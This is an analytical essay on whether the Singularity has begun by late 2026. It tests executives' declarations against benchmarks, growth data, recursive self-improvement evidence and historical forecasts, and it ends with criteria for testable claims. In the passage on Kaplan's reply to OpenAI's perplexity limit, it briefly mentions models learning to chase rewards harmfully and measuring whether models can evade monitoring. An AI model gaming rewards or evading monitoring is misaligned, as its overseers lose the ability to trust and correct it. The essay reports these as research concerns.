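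Explaining the phrase, he told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare for AGI with more urgency. Marcus, who rejected the other declarations, thought "foothills" was safer to say. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential" to "the Singularity", according to Axios.

### Stripe: a bend in the graph

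Stripe dates the start of the Singularity to 1 January 2026. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* on 29 April, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, welcomed the audience to "day 119 of the singularity", though he admitted to being "a bit tongue in cheek". By August, Stripe had told investors in a letter that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and that it had operated on that basis ever since (Stripe, 2026).

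The word "decided" is important because a company can decide to plan as if an era began on a certain day without having any theory of machine intelligence. Kahn quotes the founders as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", but those words are not in the letter. Stripe distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts" and pointed instead to a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms.

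The company's figures show such an inflection among its own customers:

- Since January, the number of companies that people set up through Atlas, its service for forming companies in Delaware, has more than doubled, as Stripe told Kahn for his November article.
- New sign-ups rose by 50% on the year before, the biggest jump Stripe has ever had.
- The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median one from 2025 had earned at the same stage.
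- Stripe's net revenue grew by 41% in the first half of the year.
- OpenRouter, a company that Stripe was buying, passes requests from software developers to AI models. The amount of text it handled was growing by 9% a week, which means doubling every eight weeks.

All of this describes one company's business. Stripe wrote that its customers grow faster than the economy partly because innovative firms are more likely to choose it. The total value of payments through Stripe had also grown by 34% in 2025, before the Singularity supposedly began. Public statistics show a smaller change. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20% growth in one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any in the formation of larger ones. The institute attributes this to AI agents doing work that founders would once have hired someone to do. That is plausible, and the higher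 earnings of Stripe's newest customers suggest that most of the new firms do real business.

A harder problem for the date is that Collison's own chart also has a large and lasting inflection in 2020. It starts in 2019 and shows a leap in new businesses at the beginning of the pandemic, and he remarked that the rate never went back down. If an inflection is enough, the Singularity began then. Stripe could reasonably answer that the rise in 2026 is steeper and that AI caused it, but that would add a condition to the definition.

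The wider economy has not changed pace. According to ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026), the IMF puts world growth in 2026 at 3.1%. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, thinks AI could add up to half a percentage point a year if countries handle it well. Even 3.6% would be far below the 20–30% that Cotra requires for transformative AI. Stanford's Takeoff Tracker graded growth in output and productivity as neutral in May.

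The idea also served Stripe's interests. The company argued that being private was a growing advantage in such unpredictable times, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that any public share offering remained on indefinite hold. The idea may still be correct, but investors had reason to ask for more evidence than the company's own sales figures.

### Clark: faster than people can follow

Marcus complained in July that nobody had defined "the Singularity". Clark has since defined it, in issue 480 of his newsletter *Import AI*, as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the advances. This definition is close to the threshold Kurzweil gave in 2005, and it compares two rates that someone could at least try to measure. Clark had already said, in his lecture at the IMF meetings in Bangkok on 17 October, that convincing evidence of the Singularity's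 beginning had appeared this year.

Clark's evidence in the lecture included test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the best AI scored 8% in January 2025 and 67.7% in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%. These are enormous gains in ability, but they don't measure the pace of science or whether people can follow it. A score of 94% also leaves little room for a test to show further acceleration.

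His more relevant example is TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics written by physicists from several countries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties percent. When the organisers looked into its apparent mistakes, the experts who had supplied the answers found subtle errors in several of their own calculations, and the final score was 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, a physicist who wrote about the results, knew of nobody who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

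Clark's strongest evidence comes from mathematics. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones and had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers, all by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Clark suggests in *Import AI 482* that people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding such papers as the machines spent producing them.

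The definition requires results to arrive faster than people absorb them, so that the backlog keeps growing, and a long reading time alone does not establish that. If AI produced 60 important theorems a month and mathematicians could digest 20, they would be 480 behind after a year and falling further behind. But if OpenAI's release mostly cleared a stock of old problems that were within reach, later releases may be smaller, and mathematicians could catch up. A few months of results cannot show which is happening. Lean does not reduce the backlog, because it can certify that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why.

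The case is weaker outside mathematics, partly for reasons Clark gave. He said the world had too few laboratories and too little equipment to test what AI scientists will propose, and he asked governments to build more. People have time to study discoveries while those discoveries wait for experiments and clinical trials. Clark claimed only that the Singularity is in its "early stages", which is easier to defend, but he did not say how an early stage differs from the years just before it.

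The forecast that drew most attention came from Anthropic's model, which projected a US economy of $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could complete a broad range of tasks on its own and its use spread quickly. Clark called these "singularity-esque conditions". The economy would have to grow by roughly 7% a year from about $31 trillion in 2025. That rate would astonish most economists, but it is only about a third of the slowest growth that Cotra would count as transformative.

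### Partial and complete recursive self-improvement

Altman, Hassabis and Clark all mention that AI now helps build AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in 2025. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive but systems were not yet improving on their own.

The partial version has arrived. According to ABC Color, 22 prominent figures in AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Clark, noted in a joint paper from the autumn that AI now writes the code companies use to develop AI, which it did not do a year earlier. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He also describes Mirendil, a new company that trained a model close to the best open ones with very little human effort.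 Mirendil expects its models to do part of the work on the next one.

The communications researcher Jon Crowcroft is unimpressed by such loops. He told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for the machine. He is right that the loop is not new, but the important question is how much each improvement speeds up the next. A tenfold increase in code does not measure that, because engineers can write ten times as much code and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and it was still well short of the level at which acceleration would sustain itself.

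A benchmark called FrontierML comes closer to measuring AI's skill at the research itself. Each of its 21 tasks gives an AI agent 12 hours on a computer and a small budget, and asks it to produce a model that does some job well, for example by gathering data and training a network. Clark reports how far the agents and a human researcher raised the average score:

| Budget per task | Human researcher | Claude Opus 5.5, the best AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model |
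|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 56.0 points | 45.4 points | 25.5 points |
| $200 | 66.1 points | 58.8 points | 29.6 points |

The best AI achieved 81% of the human gain with the small budget and 89% with the large one. With $200 it did slightly better than the person with $10. An AI that comes this close to a researcher and can run in thousands of copies is a serious contributor to AI research. But the projects were small, and choosing a whole laboratory's direction is a different job.

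Nobody has shown the complete version, in which AI does the whole job with hardly any human help. Mirendil says that it has not reached "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement", and people at the large laboratories still choose the goals and check the results. According to a summary by tomwong001 in *Recursive self-improvement*, Clark in May put the chance that a system able to train its own successor without people would appear by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He announced in October that the Singularity had begun, so what he means by the term evidently does not depend on such a system.

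Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, take Vinge to require both a machine that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence beyond our own. They argue that today's AI does not meet the first requirement, for two reasons. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed when training ends, so it learns nothing from what it does afterwards. And although it can contribute to its successor by generating data or writing code, people start and run that process.

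The first reason matters less than it seems to, because Good's machine designs a better machine and need not alter itself, just as engineers can build a faster computer without rewiring their own brains. This is still a loop, though each generation takes months instead of seconds. The second reason is good, and amounts to the distinction between partial and complete self-improvement. Riemer and Peter also write that the term has "a precise meaning", but Vinge used it in more than one sense. In one of them, a superhuman mind that never managed to improve on itself would be enough for a Singularity.

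Google DeepMind has published the fullest evidence on whether partial self-improvement is speeding up AI progress, but its statements seem to conflict. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview at the end of November, reported by The News International.

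AI can be a major cause of progress even if the pace stays steady. Suppose each round of progress takes one and a half times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, and AI makes the researchers one and a half times as productive. The round then takes as long as before. An observer of the index sees no speed-up, but the researchers know the round would have taken 50% longer without AI. But if Kavukcuoglu was also thinking of Argon's unusual score, he and the October report gave different causes for the same gain, and outsiders don't have the data to say which is right.

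METR's measure of task length is another common piece of evidence, and Clark used it in May. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is how long they take skilled people. In 2025 METR reported that the length of task AI could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A constant doubling time means only exponential growth, though at this pace the length more than triples each year, which makes each new model look like a break with the past. A shrinking doubling time would be better evidence of a runaway, but not conclusive, because, as Ord points out, high reliability alone could make this measure rise steeply.

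### The verdict under each definition

| What "begun" would mean | Who uses it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is advancing along a smooth curve | Altman | True, but it gives no starting date |
| Business trends have bent sharply upwards | Stripe | True of Stripe's customers, and also true in 2020 |
| AI helps to build better AI | Axios; Altman's "larval" version | True |
| Results arrive faster than people can understand them | Clark; Kurzweil in 2005 | Perhaps true in mathematics; not shown for science as a whole |
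| Each improvement triggers more than one other | Yudkowsky; Vinge's runaway | Undecided |
| AI improves itself without people | Riemer and Peter | False |
| Full AGI has arrived | Hassabis, before May | False by his own forecast |
| A machine outdoes everyone at everything | Good | False |
| People have merged with AI | Kurzweil in 2024 | False |
| Economic growth has risen sharply | Hanson; Nordhaus | False |

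The claim that the Singularity has begun fails most clearly under Good's definition, because people still outperform AI on FrontierML, which tests a part of AI research, the activity on which his explosion depends. Realtime-Bench, a test of speed, also provides evidence against the claim. It consists of 50 games and web tasks that require quick action, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. Clark reports that the best model passed 36% of them in real time, although models that reasoned at length came close to 70% or even 80% when the clock stopped while they thought.

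Vinge's event is less clear-cut than Good's because Vinge never said how broad a superhuman mind had to be. An AI that settles problems that defeated mathematicians for decades already exceeds the human level in one demanding field. Someone who thinks that is enough can say Vinge's event has happened, within his window of 2005 to 2030. But in most of his essay, Vinge seems to mean a broader mind that takes over progress from people, which has not happened yet.

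His prediction horizon does not settle the question either. Stripe told its investors that the world was becoming harder to predict and that many wise people's forecasts had already proved wrong. But forecasts failed before there was any AI. To establish that the horizon had arrived, someone would have to show that forecasts now fail because smarter minds are shaping events, and not because technology is moving quickly or the forecasters were poor.

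The runaway is the only case in which better data might soon change the answer. Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence against it, at least up to October, and Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence for it. If the lab's index began to climb faster while its computing power and staff grew no faster than before, AI's own contribution would be the most likely cause. A rise that came with a large new supply of chips, as Argon's did, would not change the answer.

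## Why vague definitions make the idea hard to test

The 2026 declarations were true on some definitions and false on others, so no single observation could have proved all the speakers wrong. A population count could test another forecast that came due that year. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The forecast was wrong, and researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

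### A forecast exact enough to fail

According to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the three authors collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve that fitted them best was:

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. This is a finite-time singularity, with a growth exponent r just above 2. The paper also gives a reason to expect such growth. Animals compete harder as they become more crowded, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome more obstacles and grow faster.

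The table compares the formula with the World Bank's figures, which come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
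| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 0.8% |

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the formula's failure to around 1993, when the population began to fall behind the forecast. In 1990 the formula was off by only 5% on population, but its growth rate was already a full percentage point too high, so checking growth rates would have revealed the fault years earlier than checking population.

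The formula failed because it was based on a misreading of what caused the growth. The demographer Dean Spears, cited by Último Segundo, explains that the boom came largely from falling mortality, especially among children, and death rates could not keep falling at the same pace forever. Birth rates then fell too, to slightly less than half their 1960 level. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's analysis was right up to about that time but then stopped being valid.

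The idea behind the formula does not fit what has happened since 1960. The population has more than doubled and communication has become far easier, but growth has slowed. A defender could offer several excuses, but none of them changes this. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) notes. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors did not believe that the population could become infinite, as *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out. They said only what would happen if growth continued as before, and they urged people to halve the birth rate, which people have since done.

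Yakovenko repeated the exercise with newer data. He found that a curve of this kind fits the years from 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030, but that the population has since fallen below it. He therefore replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is 8.22 billion, and the population is growing by about 75 million a year, so it has almost certainly passed his peak four years early. We can tell that his forecast failed about a year after he published it because the forecast was precise and the meaning of "population" is clear.

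### The 1998 discussion

Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea examined closely. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it, including Good, Moravec and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied. Then, for two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped technology would free people from their biological limits.

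By 11 September, Hanson was complaining that many people expected "big fast change" but agreed little about what would change or why (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The discussion kept breaking up into lists of possibilities, and no one view received enough criticism for anybody to make progress.

Without an agreed threshold, people on the same list could place the Singularity almost anywhere in time. Damien Sullivan argued that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, it had already happened, because companies design things too complex for any one mind, such as a Boeing 747. Mike Lorrey thought of it as a horizon that recedes as people become more capable, so nobody would ever reach it. No evidence could have shown either man to be wrong.

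They also lacked an agreed measure. Hanson took Vinge to claim that faster processors bring faster progress, and he tested this against economic growth. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and then computers had become vastly faster with little effect on growth. Hal Finney answered that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could soon produce ideas much faster than society adopted them. His reply was reasonable, but he did not say which measure to use instead, so Hanson could not test the claim further.

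On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. Hanson had wanted to examine Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon the change would come and how fast it would be, but he gave up the same day, concluding that these were not part of the concept. That left only the claim that big changes would come when superhumans did.

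A debate can shift in this way from a strong claim to a weak one. People were interested in a change that would probably come by 2030 and might take the blink of an eye, but the version Vinge defended under criticism had no date and no speed. He did not withdraw his dates, however, so anyone can still check them after 2030. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, had anticipated the problem. He separated the claims that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. He said that whether the first two without the third would count as a Singularity was a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

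Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's approach, which he said treated the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind. Yudkowsky saw it as a real event that happens to a civilisation and that Vinge had noticed. He wanted to discuss the Earth's Singularity because the participants could learn facts about the Earth more easily than facts about what Vinge was thinking.

People need a description to know which future event they are arguing about, even though he was right that the future does not depend on anyone's definition. Yudkowsky had accepted much of this in a message earlier the same day. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check for flaws until somebody added a specific model with assumptions others could challenge.

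Yudkowsky argued that if his model of a self-improving AI held up, so would the Singularity, and that if it failed, the reasons would probably count against every other version. The first claim is sound, since a single good example is enough to show that something is possible. The second is weaker. If no design change could greatly increase intelligence, his model of runaway self-improvement would fail, but engineers might still build a mind slightly better than any human one, which would be the event Vinge described.

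He also made a definite prediction. He said he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He never got help on that scale, so the prediction was never tested.

### Choosing the evidence afterwards

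Even a definite date is weak evidence if someone picks it after looking at the data. By late April, when the company could already see its graphs bending, Stripe's chief executive was counting the days of the Singularity from 1 January. Suppose a company follows 20 unrelated statistics, each with a one-in-twenty chance of an unusual jump in any year. At least one will jump in about 64% of years, even if nothing important is happening. Stripe could point to a plausible cause, which makes coincidence less likely, but its evidence would have been much stronger if, in 2025, it had named the statistic and the size of the jump it expected.

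Milestones leave even more room for choice. Kurzweil supports his case for accelerating change with charts of major events, from the first living things to the computer. Each chart plots the time between an event and the next one against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose own collection of milestones Kurzweil drew on, criticised this use of the data in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). The charts need milestones of equal importance, and no one can measure importance objectively.

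If a historian lists ten milestones from the past 10 years, ten from the 90 years before that, and ten from the 900 years before that, the average gap between milestones shrinks from 90 years to 9 and then to 1. But the historian may simply remember recent events better, and someone who made such a list in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500. Kurzweil answered critics of his choices by combining lists from many sources, including an encyclopaedia and a museum. This guards against one person's preferences but not against a bias towards recent events, because everyone who compiled the lists lived at about the same time.

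Modis also disagreed about the curve. In a 2002 paper he fitted thirteen sets of milestones with both an exponential and an S-curve, the logistic curve behind Sandberg's inflexion point. He preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. So Kurzweil expected an explosion and Modis a slowdown, though they used much the same milestones. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make a slowdown look less likely, but Modis could reply that a proof is not on the same scale as the origin of life or the invention of writing. That reply is hard to answer without a rule for what counts as a milestone.

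### Three curves that start out alike

Early data often cannot settle such disputes. In the next table, three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 5% a year. The second follows a hyperbola, like von Foerster's curve, and the third follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 20.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
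| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2.62 |
| 60 | 20 | – | 11 |
| 100 | 148 | – | 18 |

After four years the curves differ by less than 3%, so measurements with a 5% error cannot distinguish them. After ten years the hyperbola stands out, but the exponential and the S-curve are still within 1% of each other, even though only the S-curve will level off.

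Fitting a hyperbola does not settle the date of the singularity either. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that the old population data also fit reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17 and doomsday around 2100. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reports no clearly observable departure from von Foerster's formula, but only by using a later date than his. With the original numbers, the formula gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, when there were 7.0 billion. A later date may improve the model, but it also replaces a failed forecast with one that nobody can check for decades.

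Yakovenko suggests that such data are better plotted as 1/N than as N. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity. An exponential flattens out and never reaches zero, and an S-curve levels off above it. On this graph, the population figures after 2000 visibly bend away from the line. Researchers could plot measures of AI in the same way if the measurements were good enough.

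Current measurements are often too imprecise to show whether AI progress is accelerating. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (April 2026) looked at METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier, which suggested rapid acceleration. But METR's range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the two ends of that range are about two years of progress apart, so, as Lee points out, nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real.

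### When the yardstick decides the answer

Better measurements would not help people who disagree about what to measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure for AI in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain the model is on average, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing the result of a coin toss.

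OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki argues that ordinary tests soon become too easy, while this measure has stayed informative for years. He suggests that AI companies agree on a level they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman supported him in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said it should be used alongside other tests.

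Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates finished models.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
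| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. Companies get such gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is stronger. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways to improve their score without changing what it is meant to measure, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in harmful ways. He would combine tests of finished models with other evidence, including whether the models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research.

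The choice of measure also affects claims about acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved very quickly in 2026. Someone who defines the Singularity by perplexity would therefore see a sudden take-off after years of near-stagnation, but the capability index shows AI already improving fast during those years.

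Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. He values perplexity as a guide to abilities nobody has thought to test yet. Kaplan's index is better for judging what a model can do now. A limit that used both would need a rule, agreed in advance, for cases like o3 and GPT-4.5. Otherwise, each company could choose the measure that suited its own model.

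A prediction can also be vague even when it includes an exact number. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Almost any impressive new ability at that level would confirm his prediction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he proposed no first limit and no date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

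People can agree on the measure and still disagree about which models to count. In November METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and better than anything the public models provide. It does not establish that the acceleration will sustain itself, and outsiders cannot check METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

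### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have shown that one can state the idea clearly enough to attack it. Chalmers gave his 2010 argument named stages and time limits:

| Stage | What it means | Time limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | Within centuries | Centuries of serious effort without success |
| AI+ | More intelligent than any human | Within decades of AI | Human-level AI that stays at that level for many decades |
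| AI++ | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse | Within decades of AI+ | Superhuman AI that improves only slightly over many decades |

The limits are generous, since "decades" could mean twenty years or ninety. "Absent defeaters" could also give Chalmers a way out whenever a stage fails to arrive, but he named the kinds of defeater beforehand. If a stage is late, people can check whether there was a disaster, governments prevented the work, or researchers lost interest. He cannot blame a lack of interest when companies are spending enormous sums on AI and no government has stopped them.

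Because the stages are separate, critics can also say exactly which one they doubt. Many accept the first two but doubt the third, arguing that each improvement may be harder than the last. Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. He suggested that the difference between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing helped create the computer.

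In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. An example from the narrow range of human ability, such as Turing's, cannot show that growth will continue over many generations of machines. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it: ideas become harder to find, the slowest step in a process holds up the rest, physics sets limits, and modest gains in performance require multiplying computing power.

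His evidence on ideas includes a study of Moore's law by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This doesn't rule out an explosion, because output grew much faster than research effort. In those four decades or so, effort doubled just over four times while the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, and an explosion requires only that the ratio be above one. Ideas can become much harder to find and still come fast enough if the number of researchers grows with the technology, as it could if the researchers were programs running on those chips. However, factories would slow this loop down, and estimates of the ratio for software are much closer to one.

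Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because nobody knows which step will be slowest. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against his claim for the next few steps of progress, but the claim covers many more. Physical limits are his weakest argument, since they might lie far above the human level. His argument about computing power again depends on the scale, because a chess rating that rises by equal amounts may not reflect a growing ability to do useful research.

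Neither man has won this argument, but it has progressed, unlike the 1998 discussion. Thorstad specified the growth claim he rejects, so others can calculate what his evidence implies for it, and METR's findings are directly relevant to it. Even if he is right, AI could still become several times as capable as the best human researchers, because he disputes only growth that continues well past that point.

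### In defence of loose terms

A word can be useful without a precise definition. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they can still tell Britain in 1700 from Britain in 1900. Similarly, few people would have claimed in 1960, when computers did little beyond calculation, that the Singularity had happened. If AI did all scientific research without help and the economy doubled every month, few would deny that something deserving the name had happened.

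This defence works for the word but does little for the 2026 declarations. A vague boundary does no harm in cases far from it, but the declarations concerned a year that is close to it on several definitions. The speakers therefore needed to say which definition they were using, just as anyone who says at dusk that night has fallen has to explain how dark it must be to count as night.

Another defence is that "the Singularity" names a family of hypotheses, which people can test one by one. Eden and his colleagues took this approach after finding in 2009 that they could not tell exactly which arguments the critics were attacking. They invited supporters and opponents to write essays for a book with the plural title *Singularity Hypotheses*, and printed a short rebuttal after each essay. Eden complains that critics often refute the plots of films about robot uprisings, which does not test any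 serious version of the idea.

The Singularity hypotheses can be tested one by one only if the evidence about each is counted separately. If Modis is right that progress follows an S-curve, it will not accelerate forever, but it might still level off well above human intelligence. AI already helps to build better AI, which confirms one modest hypothesis but adds little support to the claim that people will merge with machines. Supporters and critics both go wrong when they treat the success or failure of one hypothesis as evidence about all of them.

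Loose terms are also useful early on. People began studying heat with only a rough idea of what it was, long before they had thermometers. Yudkowsky's insistence on discussing the future itself makes most sense as advice for this stage, when it is too soon to know which details matter. But people needed thermometers to settle some questions that they could not settle by arguing about warmth, and whether the Singularity has begun is also a question that calls for measurement.

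### What a testable claim must state

A claim about the Singularity or a take-off is testable if it states the following in advance:

1. The quantity that will change, the scale, and who will measure it. Outsiders must be able to see the data, including data on unreleased models if those count.
2. The threshold, and a reason for choosing it.
3. The dates between which the change will happen, or how soon it will follow some other event that people can recognise.
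4. The circumstances, such as a war or a legal ban, that would excuse a failure.
5. What people who reject the claim expect instead. A result that both sides predict cannot decide between them.
6. The result that would make the person give up the claim.

Christiano's doubling test meets the first two requirements and gives the order of events, but it needs a deadline. Von Foerster's forecast met nearly all the requirements.

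Someone who claims that AI progress has become a runaway could make the claim testable with a specific prediction. An independent auditor would score every model that the three largest AI companies finish, released or not, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The person would predict that the best score will rise at least twice as much in 2028 as in 2027, even though the companies' computing power and staff grow no faster than before. Only a war or a legal limit on training would excuse a failed prediction. People who expect steady progress predict about the same rise in both years. If the rise in 2028 is no larger than in 2027, the person who made the claim would accept that the runaway had not begun. A larger rise that is less than double would leave the question open.
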